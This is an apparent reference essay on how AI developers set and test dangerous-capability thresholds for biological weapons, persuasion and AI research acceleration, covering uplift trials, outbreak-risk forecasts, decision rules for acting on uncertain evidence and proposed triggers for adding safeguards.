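Anthropic's current thresholds describe abilities and contain no uplift ratio. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, defines two levels for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **CB-2:** the model can replace the scarce human experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of that kind.

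Anthropic treats its leading models as having reached CB-1, though it says it is hard to be fully confident either way. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic has committed to keeping at least its 2025 level of protection at these thresholds, including filters, access controls and security measures, whatever its competitors do.

The evidence on CB-2 is largely expert judgement. Experts rated the help from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. This disagreement suggests that a panel of three is too small for a firm conclusion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2,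 but criticizes the small number of experts and the lack of an outside assessment.

The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, it previously referred to helping moderately resourced teams that have expert support. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only a model's ability to replace scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help develop a weapon.

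A model can fall short of CB-2 and still be dangerous. Anthropic described its decision on the earlier Claude Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also described their biological thresholds in words. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" level at meaningful help for novices to create known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 used the tools of 2023 as its baseline. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, a model reaches the threshold if it helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold is the closest of the three to the harm calculation, although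 it doesn't specify a number of attempts or a change in success rates.

### What happened to persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk in its first framework, published in December 2023, but dropped it from the April 2025 version. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Persuasion is not among the four threat models in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1.

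Because of these choices, two of the three companies have no obvious trigger point for results from persuasion trials. A new model could move opinions twice as much as its predecessor in a trial without reaching any of the catastrophic risk thresholds in those documents.

### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

In the latest test of this approach, Anthropic decided in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. In one exercise, teams of scientists had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

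Mowshowitz expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts that Anthropic's method will catch that change in advance. The doubt seems reasonable, because fixing one bad step can suddenly make a long job feasible. The fix might also be a better way of using an existing model, which tests run only before release would miss.

Scoring each step separately would give more warning. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes triggers for particular bottlenecks, such as the time people need to finish a task or how often a human has to correct the model. It also points out that concluding a model has crossed one of the present thresholds takes evidence about nearly the whole process of making a weapon, which a company can't ethically test, while finding one missing part is enough to conclude that the model hasn't.

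The same problem affects assistance with AI research. One of Anthropic's tests is whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic about 1.9-fold, and possibly as much as threefold. If that is right, the true speedup could well be more than twofold. Mowshowitz disagrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not reach the threshold.

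Staff surveys can't settle whether a model falls just above or just below an alarming threshold. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 employees how much the model increased their productivity, and part of its test for ruling out danger was a median below threefold. The median was twofold, but the mean was 3.2-fold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concludes that a similar survey in a later Anthropic report provides little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people judge their own gains poorly.

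### What a larger effect would mean for outbreaks

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough way to connect a trial's result to harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the chance that a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. The forecasters then re-estimated this chance assuming that a repeat of the laboratory trial in 2026 had found various results.

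| Share of novices with AI who finish the core tasks | Median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, against 5% without AI | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold uplift thus corresponded to roughly double the risk. The risk rises less than the uplift because outbreaks can also come from laboratory accidents, governments and trained scientists, which don't depend on novices. The absolute increase is still large. If an outbreak killed exactly 100,000 people, an extra 0.4 percentage points of risk would mean 400 expected deaths in a year.

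These forecasts don't isolate the harm caused by novices. A model that helped a quarter of novices finish the tasks would probably help experts too, so forecasters may have raised their estimates partly for that reason. The forecasters also disagreed widely in the original survey, where the middle half of their risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. That 200-fold range narrowed after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

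The actual result had a modest influence on forecasts of an outbreak. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

In a post for METR, Luca Righetti, who worked on the trial, gives a 15-point uplift as an example of a future result that would be easier to interpret now that the trial has provided a baseline. Righetti explains that experts used to disagree about how well novices would do without AI. From the 6.6% baseline, a 15-point uplift would bring the success rate to nearly 22%, about 3.3 times as high. In the forecasts above, each extra 10 points of success adds roughly 0.2 points to the outbreak risk, so a 15-point uplift would add about 0.3 points.

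### When to act

An evaluator should act when the effect is likely enough to exceed a level chosen beforehand. "Likely enough" depends on the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the true effect exceeds the level, F the cost of acting when it doesn't (a false alarm) and M the cost of failing to act when it does (a miss). Acting is better on average if:

p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F ÷ (F + M)

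If missing a real danger is four times as bad as raising a false alarm, the evaluator should act when the probability that the danger is real exceeds 20%. If it is 19 times as bad, the threshold falls to 5%. An evaluator who waits for statistical significance is using a threshold that doesn't take into account how bad either error would be.

False alarms can do real harm. When Anthropic's filters flag a biology question as possibly dangerous, they switch the user to a less capable model, which can interrupt ordinary medical or educational work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85% in testing, mainly by reducing false positives, so the earlier filters had evidently been interrupting a great deal of harmless work.

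Misses are harder to count, and they can happen even when a company has set the right trigger, because the safeguard it calls for may not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. WDBO reports that nearly all the cases in an Anthropic report on misuse involved older models. Anthropic had given these models lighter safeguards because it judged them well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology.

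A trial can correctly show that a safeguard is needed, but too late for the company to build one in time. Righetti advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good ones take months to build. Using them early also lets a company find and fix their false positives. The company then has to decide separately when to start building a safeguard and when it must work reliably, and the decision to start should require much less evidence.

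### Reading a null result

A trial that finds no significant effect is reassuring only if the upper end of its confidence interval is below the dangerous level. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower than the internet group's, but the 95% confidence interval includes gains of up to about 7 points. The trial therefore rules out Righetti's 15-point uplift for novices with mid-2025 models, but not a doubling of the internet group's success rate, which would be a gain of about 6.6 points.

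If a trial had flaws that made AI look less useful than it would be to a real attacker, the relevant upper limit on the effect is higher than the top of the confidence interval. A null result is weak evidence about a model much newer than the one tested, even if the interval is narrow.

### Proposed triggers

The triggers below are this reference's proposal, not any company's policy. Each percentage is the probability, after shrinkage, that the true effect is at least as large as the one in the second column.

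| Trial | Effect that matters | Replicate | Add safeguards | Restrict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | Threefold gain for novices on a realistic stand-in task that at least 5% finish without AI | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Persuasion | Average opinion on a policy across an electorate still shifted by 0.5 points after six months | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Assistance | Unaided performance lower by 0.20 SD | 20% | 50% | 80% |

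"Replicate" means running another trial, preferably with a different team. The other two steps depend on the risk. For uplift, a company could add filters, then limit the model to verified users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a similar arrangement already in place for its newest model. Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards. For persuasion, a company could stop its customers from instructing a model to campaign covertly, then block political persuasion altogether. A school could switch to a tutor that withholds answers, then remove the tool from lessons.

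Before any new trial, the mixture prior for laboratory work gives a 13% chance that uplift is at least threefold. That is above 5%, so a trial with current models is justified. If that trial found the fourfold gain in the earlier example, the probability would rise to 38%, and the company should add safeguards. If a larger trial then found the same gain, its result alone would put the probability at about 86%, and the company should restrict access.

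The persuasion trigger depends heavily on how many people the AI reaches. If 10% of an electorate had persuasive conversations, those conversations would need a lasting effect of 5 points to shift the electorate's average by 0.5 points. The proposed prior gives this only about a 3% chance. If 25% had such conversations, a lasting effect of 2 points would be enough, and the probability would be 50%. A company could therefore reach the trigger because its chatbot became more popular, even if the model hadn't changed.

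Suppose an assistance trial with 400 students per group found that an AI tutor lowered exam scores by 0.30 SD. Using the prior for unaided learning, the estimated true loss would be about 0.25 SD, with a 77% chance that it exceeds 0.20 SD. The school should change the tool but wouldn't have to withdraw it. Assistance with AI research needs a separate threshold for alarm, and Anthropic's threshold of a sustained doubling is reasonable if an outside group measures it.

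Evaluators should publish the outcome, the level, the probabilities and the resulting actions before the trial starts. They should also name who will decide, because the people who would lose money from a delay have a reason to find the result unconvincing.

### Stricter or looser?

Lowering a trigger reduces the chance of missing a real danger but increases the chance of a false alarm. In a laboratory trial as imprecise as the one in the fourfold example, an estimate of about threefold would just reach the 20% trigger, and an estimate of about 2.3-fold would reach a 10% trigger.

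| Trigger for adding safeguards | False alarms if the true effect is 1.4-fold | Misses if the true effect is fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 28% |
| 10% | 16% | 13% |

The case for the stricter 10% trigger is strongest when a company can't undo a release. Righetti's proposal to run large trials about twice a year assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards after release. It can't do so once people have downloaded the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. A stricter trigger also makes sense for trials with experts, since even a 1.5-fold gain could matter if many of them already succeed without AI.

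One reason for looser triggers is that little evidence supports the priors. The 13% chance of at least a threefold effect in laboratory work depends on a judgement that a jump has a 15% chance of happening. If that figure were 5%, the 13% would fall to about 6%. Restrictions also achieve less if a similar model is freely available elsewhere, and they can slow vaccine research and other work that reduces the same risk. For assistance, looser triggers seem right in most cases, because a school that notices falling scores can change course the following term.
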